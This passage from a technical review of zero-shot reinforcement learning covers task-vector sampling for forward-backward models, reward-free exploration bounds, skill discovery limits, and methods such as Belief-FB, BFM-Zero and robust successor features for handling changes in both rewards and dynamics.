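Most successor-feature and FB systems draw task vectors uniformly from a sphere, so every direction in the feature space is equally likely. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that this wastes training, because all policies earn about the same reward in most directions.

Let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the expected discounted features that a policy collects from the start of an episode. Its return on task $z$ is $(\psi^{\pi})^{\top}z$. For uniformly drawn task vectors, the average variance of the return across policies is

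$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}\left((\psi^{\pi})^{\top}z\right)\right] = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i,$$

where each $\lambda_i$ measures how much the policies differ along one direction. If they differ in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, this average is 0.04 when $d = 50$ and 0.002 when $d = 1000$. Bendib and colleagues prove that it goes to zero as $d$ grows, on the assumption that each new dimension eventually adds almost no variation because the environment itself stays the same.

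Small differences in return make it harder to distinguish good policies from bad ones, because the networks' errors don't shrink with the differences. If training were exact, small differences would be harmless, since multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which policy is best.

To fix this, they cut about 10,000 segments of random length from the recordings. For each segment, they sum the discounted features and scale the result to length 1, which gives the task vector under which that segment earns the highest return. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

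Bendib and colleagues tested this on the simulated cheetah, walker and quadruped, with several ways of obtaining features. It beat uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and matched it in the other two, with an average gain of 20%. They also tried simpler ways of using the recordings.

| Source of training tasks | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
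| Pieces of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to the pieces | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole recordings work badly because they combine many behaviours, and a quadruped that falls early spends most of its recording on the ground. Part of the gain comes from using pieces of recordings, and part from fitting the mixture, which can produce tasks that lie between the recorded ones. On the quadruped, the difference between using pieces with and without the mixture is smaller than the variation between training runs.

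The new sampling mattered most with long task vectors. With uniform sampling, scores often fell rapidly beyond 100 dimensions, and the cheetah and walker almost failed at 750 and 1,000. With the new sampling, scores stayed fairly stable. Tu and colleagues also found a drop at 500 dimensions, but it came from estimating the task vector from too few labels after training.

Bendib and colleagues also mixed uniform tasks back in. Scores fell as the share of uniform tasks rose, so a broader prior was worse here. But the test tasks were ordinary movements such as walking, running and jumping. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours that are possible but rare in the recordings may be under-represented. The uniform prior might work better for those behaviours, but these experiments don't test that.

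### What a short task vector costs

A short task vector has to group different rewards together, however well the designer chooses the prior. Suppose there are four equally likely reward functions over the three doors.

| Reward function | Left door | Right door | Middle door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Without a task vector, the agent opens the middle door, because on average it pays 0.7 and each side door pays 0.5. Now suppose the task vector records only which side door is better. If its value is "left", the reward function is 1 or 2, so the left door pays 1 and the middle door pays 0.7 on average. The agent therefore opens the left door. By the same reasoning, it opens the right door when the value is "right", so it always earns 1. An agent with full information earns 1.2 on average, because it also opens the middle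 door whenever that pays 1.4.

The task vector could instead record whether the middle door gives a reward. The agent then earns 1.4 half the time, but otherwise has to guess between the side doors and earns 0.5 on average, for an overall average of 0.95. Recording the better side door yields 1.0, so it is the best choice if the task vector can take only two values. If the middle door's reward were 1.6 instead of 1.4, recording whether it gives a reward would be better (1.05 against 1.0). The best description therefore depends on the prior, including the sizes of the rewards.

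Identifying the reward function exactly takes four labels, but three ("left", "right" and "middle") are enough to earn 1.2, because reward functions 2 and 4 have the same best action. A task vector therefore only needs to distinguish reward functions that require different behaviour.

### Three places to lose return

Di Ventura and colleagues extend the three terms of their bound for successor features to other zero-shot methods. The terms are inference error, where the procedure for choosing a policy misses the best one; reward error, where the system's description of the reward differs from the true reward; and approximation error, where the learned values or features are inaccurate.

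For a method that learns values directly from an encoded reward, as FRE does, giving different reward functions the same task vector causes approximation error. In the four-reward door example, suppose the task vector records only which side door is better. Reward functions 1 and 2 then share a task vector, but the middle door is worth 0 under the first and 1.4 under the second. The network must give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.7 for one of them, however large the network is.

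The division also helps identify which error grows when users ask for rewards unlike those in the prior. With universal successor features and FB, it is approximation error, because their networks fit rewards far from the training ones less well. A system that searches a library of stored policies has more inference error instead, because the library may contain no suitable policy.

In the 104-cell grid world, FB had no reward error, because it doesn't assume that rewards are linear in fixed features. Its largest loss was inference error, caused by compressing the successor measure. As $d$ grew, inference error fell but approximation error rose.

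### The data needed for every reward

A policy that serves every reward function also needs more experience than one trained for a single reward. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) calculate how much more in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first explores without rewards. It is then given arbitrary reward functions and has to compute a near-optimal policy for each without collecting more data.

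Their algorithm uses something like the random-goal prior. For each state and each step of the episode, it defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then runs randomly chosen policies from this set, records the transitions, estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect any return.

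With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and an acceptable loss of $\epsilon$, the number of exploration episodes is, apart from logarithms and smaller terms, at most of order

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}.$$

They also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, compared with about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ for one reward function known in advance. Preparing for every reward function therefore multiplies the minimum number of episodes by about $S$, or about 100 in a world with 100 states.

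The extra factor arises because the agent has to know more about each action. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with unknown probabilities. For one reward function, the agent needs only the average value of the room it will end up in, but to cover all reward functions it needs all 100 probabilities, because a reward function could reward only the rooms whose probabilities the agent has overestimated.

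Jin and colleagues left open whether a short list of rewards fixed beforehand would need less data. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that it does, and gives an algorithm for $N$ reward functions whose data requirement grows with $\log N$ and only linearly with $S$. For a thousand rewards, the natural logarithm is about 7. A designer who can list the likely rewards may therefore need far less data than one who wants to prepare for every possible reward.

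Linear structure in the environment can also reduce the data needed. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give an algorithm for environments whose dynamics and rewards are both linear in known features. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of features and the episode length, not on the number of states. But if only the optimal values are linear in the features, the agent may need an exponential amount of data.

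### Skills do not cover every reward

One way to prepare for unknown rewards is to use no reward prior and learn a varied set of policies, called skills. When a reward function arrives, the agent tries the skills and keeps the best. Many skill-discovery methods maximise the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits, which measures how easily an observer could tell from the states which skill the agent is using:

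$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\rho(s\mid z)\,\Vert\,\rho(s)\right)\right].$$

Here $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the occupancy measure of skill $z$, $\rho(s)$ is the average over all skills, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different the two are.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every skill learned this way is optimal for some reward that depends on the state. But with $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are in general at most $S$ distinct skills and up to $A^S$ distinct optimal behaviours. For 10 states and 4 actions, the limits are 10 skills and 1,048,576 behaviours. A longer skill vector doesn't raise the limit on skills and only produces duplicates.

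The proof works by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. At the optimum, all the skills are equally far from their average occupancy measure. That average has $S-1$ unknowns, because its $S$ entries add up to 1, and the common distance is one more, which makes $S$ in total. Each skill adds an equation that these unknowns must satisfy, so there can be at most $S$ skills, except in special cases. There may be fewer, as in one of the paper's three-state examples, where the method learns only two.

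The skills are still useful as a starting point for further training. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills' average occupancy measure is the best starting point if someone then picks the worst possible reward and the agent is penalised for moving away from its starting behaviour. They call the adaptation procedure in the proof idealised because it changes the occupancy measure directly, whereas real algorithms change a network's weights and need exploration to determine how that affects the states the agent visits.

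Ollivier found that VISR, a skill-discovery method that learns features by encouraging diverse behaviour, almost maximises the expected return under a white-noise prior over rewards. It differs from exact maximisation only in how it scales the features and task vectors. The best features for that prior are narrow, which helps explain why skill-discovery methods tend to produce specialised behaviour.

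## When rewards and dynamics vary together

FB and successor features prepare one policy for many reward functions under a single set of dynamics, whereas domain randomization prepares one policy for many dynamics under a single reward function. A robot used outside the laboratory needs to handle changes in both.

The corridor example illustrates both gaps. Suppose we toss two coins before each episode. One determines whether the buttons work normally or in reverse, and the other determines which end holds the goal.

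| What the agent has | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Memory, but no information about the goal | 20 |
| The goal's location, but no memory | 310 |
| Both | 11 |

An agent that has memory but isn't told the goal's location walks to one end and, if the goal isn't there, to the other. Without memory, it can only press at random, as in the earlier example, even if it knows where the goal is.

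When FB is trained on recordings from both button settings, each button moves the agent right in half of the recordings and left in the other half. $F$ therefore learns identical predictions for the two buttons under every task vector, so even a perfect description of the reward doesn't help the agent choose between them.

### What FB learns from mixed recordings

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, demonstrated this failure on a 9 × 9 grid whose door positions vary between layouts. The agent observes its coordinates but not the layout. The researchers trained FB on recordings of random movement, then checked which action each of many random task vectors favoured in one state. After training on a single layout, most of the vectors favoured the same, correct action for reaching the goal. After training on a mixture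 of layouts, the vectors favoured different actions, and the resulting policy was suboptimal in every layout, including those in the recordings.

Bobrin and colleagues describe this as averaging over possible futures. Because FB's loss uses single transitions and $F$ has no input that identifies the layout, FB learns the successor measure of a world with averaged dynamics. It treats a door that is open in half of the layouts as one that lets the agent through on half of its attempts. This is the drawbridge error from earlier, and it gives the agent a reason to keep pushing against a wall. In a larger test with four connected rooms, FB's policy tried to walk through walls.

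They also prove a bound. For rewards of size at most $R$, the average loss in an environment that the recordings cover is at most

$$\frac{3R}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_k + \Delta\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the smallest worst-case error that any $F$ and $B$ of the given size could achieve over $k$ training environments, and $\Delta$ is the extra error from limited data and imperfect training. Adding an environment can't reduce $\varepsilon_k$, because the worst case over a larger set is at least as bad. The guarantee can therefore weaken as training covers more environments.

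But a weaker guarantee doesn't mean a worse policy. Bobrin and colleagues point out that more environments can also bring more data, which reduces $\Delta$, so the net effect has to be measured in experiments. The corridor is the stronger argument for the failure, because the two buttons look identical there regardless of network size.

### Adding a belief about the physics

Their remedy, Belief-FB, gives $F$ the missing information. A transformer reads a set of transitions from one environment, without rewards and in no particular order, and outputs a vector $h$. A second network has to predict each next state from the current state, the action and $h$, which pushes $h$ to describe whatever distinguishes this environment from the others. The factorisation becomes

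$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,[h;z])^{\top}B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+).$$

$B$ doesn't receive $h$, because giving it $h$ made the results worse. In a new environment, the agent first explores at random to obtain $h$, and the user's reward function determines $z$ as before.

Rotation-FB also changes how task vectors are sampled. With FB's usual uniform sampling, all environments share the same task vectors, and their policies still interfere. Rotation-FB instead draws the vectors from a cone around $h$, which gives each environment its own region of the sphere. Bobrin and colleagues prove that the error depends on the number of environments in the most crowded cone, not the total number, but only if each cone has its own network weights. An ordinary shared network doesn't meet that condition, so the theorem explains the idea but doesn't guarantee the result.

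The tests of both methods used two kinds of random maze, with 30 training layouts and 20 new ones, and a simulated ant running in wind from 16 training directions and 4 new ones. Each entry gives the score in the training environments, then in the new ones. "Environment index" is FB with a label for each training environment.

| Method | Four rooms | Point mass in a maze | Ant in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
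| FB | 0.25 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 |
| HILP | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 410 / 410 |
| Environment index | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 |
| Belief-FB | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 680 / 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 |

In new wind directions, FB scored 250, the same as random actions. Bobrin and colleagues summarise their gain over the baselines as up to twofold. In the new environments, Rotation-FB scored 1.6 to 3 times as high as HILP. The environment index gave the best scores in training and the worst in new environments, for the same reason that a bare task index is useless for a new task.

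The ant's vectors $h$ lay almost exactly on a circle, ordered by wind direction, and the vectors for the four new directions fell in the right places. This is good evidence that the encoder learned the physics rather than just memorising the training environments.

Identifying a maze takes longer than identifying the corridor's buttons. Scores were poor when the encoder received fewer than 100 transitions (one full episode), because a short walk passes only a few of the doors. The method needs this exploration, so it isn't strictly zero-shot with respect to the dynamics. Random exploration could miss the crucial doors in a bigger maze.

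The experiments tested few reward functions. Each four-room layout had three goals, each point-mass maze had one, and the ant always had to run forwards. These tests therefore don't rule out a possible drawback of the cones. A user's reward function determines $z$ through $B$, which is the same for every layout, so $z$ may fall outside the cone on which the network trained for the current layout. A test with many rewards in every layout would show how often this matters.

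### BFM-Zero on a real humanoid

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) combined domain randomization with FB on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It started from FB-CPR, the version of FB that uses motion recordings to keep the policy close to human movement, with 40 recordings of several minutes each.

The policy receives only what the robot can measure: joint positions and velocities, how fast the body is rotating, and the direction of gravity. Its input also includes the measurements and actions from the previous four steps. At 50 steps per second, that is less than a tenth of a second of history, which is enough to show how the body responded to the last few commands. In training, the networks that evaluate the policy also receive the full simulated state, including quantities the real robot can't measure.

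Li and colleagues trained with 1,024 simulated robots in parallel for about 192 million steps. They randomized friction, joint offsets, the mass of each body part (by up to 5% either way) and the centre of mass (by up to 2 cm), and added sensor noise and pushes. Their mass ranges are far narrower than those of Peng and colleagues, and prepare the policy for uncertainty about one particular robot.

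The policy maximises

$$F^{\top}z + \lambda_D Q_D + \lambda_R Q_R.$$

$Q_D$ rewards human-like movement, as in FB-CPR. $Q_R$ penalises behaviour that could damage the robot or that the simulator models badly, such as pushing a joint to its limit, changing actions abruptly or letting the feet slip. These penalties apply for every $z$, so the user's reward function is only part of what the robot optimises.

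Li and colleagues evaluated the model on 24 reward functions for standing, walking, turning, sitting, crouching and raising the arms, including combinations. The highest possible score is 500. They computed each task vector from 400,000 states the agent visited in training. The privileged model in the table gives the policy the full simulated state and trains without randomization, so it can't run on the real robot. Lower is better for both kinds of error.

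| Model | Tested in | Reward score | Motion-tracking error | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Training simulator, fixed physics | 299.3 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| BFM-Zero | Training simulator, randomized physics | 221.9 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| BFM-Zero | Second simulator, randomized physics | 207.3 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

The reward score of the deployable model is 26% below that of the privileged model, while its tracking error is only 2% higher. The reward gap can't be attributed to randomization alone, because the deployable model trained with randomized physics and its policy also receives less information. Li and colleagues also tested each model in its own kind of environment. Training the two missing combinations (full state with randomized physics, and sensor history with fixed physics) would separate the causes. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, similarly says that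 matched ablations are needed to separate the contributions of methods for crossing the gap between simulation and reality.

Some evidence suggests that randomization isn't the main cause. Li and colleagues report that switching randomization and the penalties on or off made little difference to scores in simulation, although both were essential on the real robot. If that holds for the reward score, most of the 26% must come from the policy's poorer information.

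Randomization may also hurt performance indirectly, by making it harder to compute the task vector. When Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with different samples of states, the policy for standing still was occasionally very poor. They suspect that data from randomized physics are more variable and make the calculation less reliable. In a follow-up, they computed the task vectors from the motion recordings, which contain no randomization. The average reward score rose, although the agent's own experience gave better policies for less common tasks such as turning or crouching. Their explanation is plausible, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomization, because the recordings also resemble the test tasks more closely.

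The drop between the two simulators is easier to interpret because the same model was tested in both. Its reward score fell by 6.6% in the simulator it had not trained in, which suggests that randomization and history together made it fairly robust to changed physics.

A single model controlled the real robot as it followed recorded dances and walks, moved between target poses, and got up after someone dragged it to the ground. When the model was given reward functions, the robot walked at requested velocities, sat, crouched and raised its arms. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms up. These reward tests were demonstrations of selected tasks, without scores. For motion tracking, Li and colleagues measured six movements and found an average error of 1.14 on the robot, compared with 0.80 in the randomized simulator. The difference is about 0.012 radians per joint,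 or two thirds of a degree.

Li and colleagues also tested changes that the policy couldn't handle unaided. With a 4 kg weight fixed to its torso, the robot tried to stand on one leg and hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched for a better task vector, starting from the original one, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same network weights. In a separate test with altered friction, adjusting a sequence of task vectors reduced the tracking error of a leap by about 29%.

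### Exploring without motion recordings

BFM-Zero relies on human recordings to find useful behaviour, and nobody has comparable recordings for four-legged robots. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) uses no such recordings. In its experiments, an FB agent that explored with random task vectors kept collecting similar, mostly slow movements and dragged its feet. Penalising the dragging made exploration worse, probably because a robot that stands still incurs almost no penalty.

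The paper's method, FB-MEBE, estimates how often the agent has visited each kind of state and sets rarely visited states as goals:

$$z = B(s), \qquad \Pr(s) \propto q(s)^{-\beta},$$

where $q$ is the estimated density of visits and $\beta = 2$. A state with half the density of another is therefore four times as likely to become a goal. The agent explores this way 80% of the time and uses random task vectors for the rest. The designer chooses the quantities over which to measure density: the robot's horizontal velocity for walking tasks, and the direction of gravity relative to its body for tilting tasks.

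In simulation, FB-MEBE had the highest average score on 17 velocity tasks and was about level with the best alternative on orientation tasks. Its advantage was largest at high speeds and steep angles, where the other methods had collected little data. It did worse at small angles, which random exploration already covers. The same policy also ran on a real Unitree Go2. An operator set speed, tilt and height with a joystick, and the robot could, for example, walk forwards with its body pitched at 15 degrees.

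Training randomized friction from 0.5 to 1.5 and the mass of the robot's trunk by up to 2 kg either way. The policy receives only the current sensor readings and its last action, so it has little information to identify the physics and must rely mostly on behaviour that works across the whole range. This was enough for walking and tilting on the real robot, but the paper doesn't test larger changes in physics.

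The range of rewards is also limited, because $B$ receives only the velocity, rotation, tilt and height of the body. An operator can use any reward function of these quantities, but can't reward the robot for lifting a particular paw.

### The return is linear in the reward but not in the dynamics

These systems use different mechanisms for rewards and physics. *Robust Successor Features*, from September 2026, tries to treat them alike. It assumes that both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features:

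$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top}\mathbf w, \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = \chi(s,a,s')^{\top}\mathbf p.$$

A network then learns a matrix $\tau$ that gives the value of an action as

$$Q \approx \mathbf p^{\top}\,\tau(s,a,\mathbf z,\mathbf q)\,\mathbf w.$$

Here $\mathbf w$ and $\mathbf p$ describe the new task's reward and dynamics, and $\mathbf z$ and $\mathbf q$ identify the policy that is optimal for reward weights $\mathbf z$ under dynamics weights $\mathbf q$.

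The formula is exact only for changes in reward, even though it looks symmetric. Changing $\mathbf w$ gives the policy's true value under the new reward, but changing $\mathbf p$ updates only the first transition, because every later step inside $\tau$ still follows the old dynamics $\mathbf q$. The result in the drawbridge example has the same cause.

The paper extends the bound for successor features to this setting. If the agent uses generalized policy improvement over a library of solved tasks $(\mathbf z, \mathbf q)$, it loses at most

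$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min\left(\lVert\mathbf w-\mathbf z\rVert + \frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\lVert\mathbf z\rVert\right) + \frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert\mathbf w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max\kappa + \lVert\mathbf w\rVert\,\epsilon\right),$$

where $\kappa$ bounds the difference between the new dynamics and those of a library task, and $\epsilon$ is the network's error. The minimum and maximum run over the library. One good match is enough for the reward, but every library task must have similar dynamics, since any of them might determine the agent's choice of action.

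Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the features and weights have length 1, so no return exceeds 100. A mismatch of $\kappa = 0.0001$ in a single library task makes the middle term alone allow a loss of 198, so the bound guarantees nothing. The agent can avoid this by querying the network at the new task itself, with $\mathbf q = \mathbf p$ and $\mathbf z = \mathbf w$. Both dynamics terms then vanish, leaving only the network's error on dynamics it hasn't trained on.

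The experiments used a 3 × 4 grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The agent trained on four combinations of slipperiness and cost per step, then was tested on 620 combinations with the true weights provided. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states. Universal successor features, trained on the same four environments but with no input for the dynamics, did so in 86.7%. Their value estimates were most accurate near the average slipperiness of the training environments, so here too a network with no information about the dynamics had learned something close to the average dynamics. In a separate test, the agent estimated the weights from its own experience and adapted within 50 steps.

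The linearity assumption suits this grid unusually well because an agent that moves as intended 80% of the time behaves exactly like a random mixture of one that does so 65% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time. It suits friction less well, since a floor of medium friction isn't a random mixture of ice and rubber. The paper also provides the features in advance and leaves learning them to future work.

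### One mechanism or two?

In principle, one mechanism can handle changes in both rewards and dynamics, as RL²'s memory did on random MDPs. Belief-FB and BFM-Zero instead handle them separately, using recent experience to adapt to the dynamics and a task vector to represent the reward.

The main reason to treat rewards and dynamics separately is that the person giving the robot a job usually knows the reward function but not the friction. The training program can also reuse a recorded transition for a new reward but not for new physics. A designer could merge the task vector and the belief into one input, but the program would still have to treat the two parts differently during training.

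Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossBFM*, took the division further by changing the robot's whole body. They froze BFM-Zero's task-vector space and trained an encoder that maps the movements of other humanoids into it, so that a task vector keeps its meaning from robot to robot. They had adapted the same recorded motions to every robot, so they already knew the G1's task vector for each moment of a motion on a new robot. They still had to train a separate policy for each robot to carry out the task vectors. All 41 reward functions they tried worked on three humanoids, and the process took about 10 hours on one graphics card, compared with more than 100 to train a model like BFM-Zero again.

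Most work still studies one kind of variation at a time. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which is about legged robots, defines a family of simulators and a real world that differ in dynamics but share a single reward function. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* covers transfer across tasks in a separate section, and defines this as the case where the reward, goal or demonstration changes while the body and environment stay sufficiently compatible.

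The division of labour depends on that compatibility, and on the reward not depending on hidden physical properties. The second condition fails in the PrivilegedDreamer sorting task, where the object's unknown mass determines which side is correct. The user can state the sorting rule, but the agent must estimate the mass to know which side earns the reward.

The search found a task vector that made the robot balance with a 4 kg payload attached, so the vector was compensating for the changed physics as well as describing a task. It may not be the best vector for standing on one leg without the payload.
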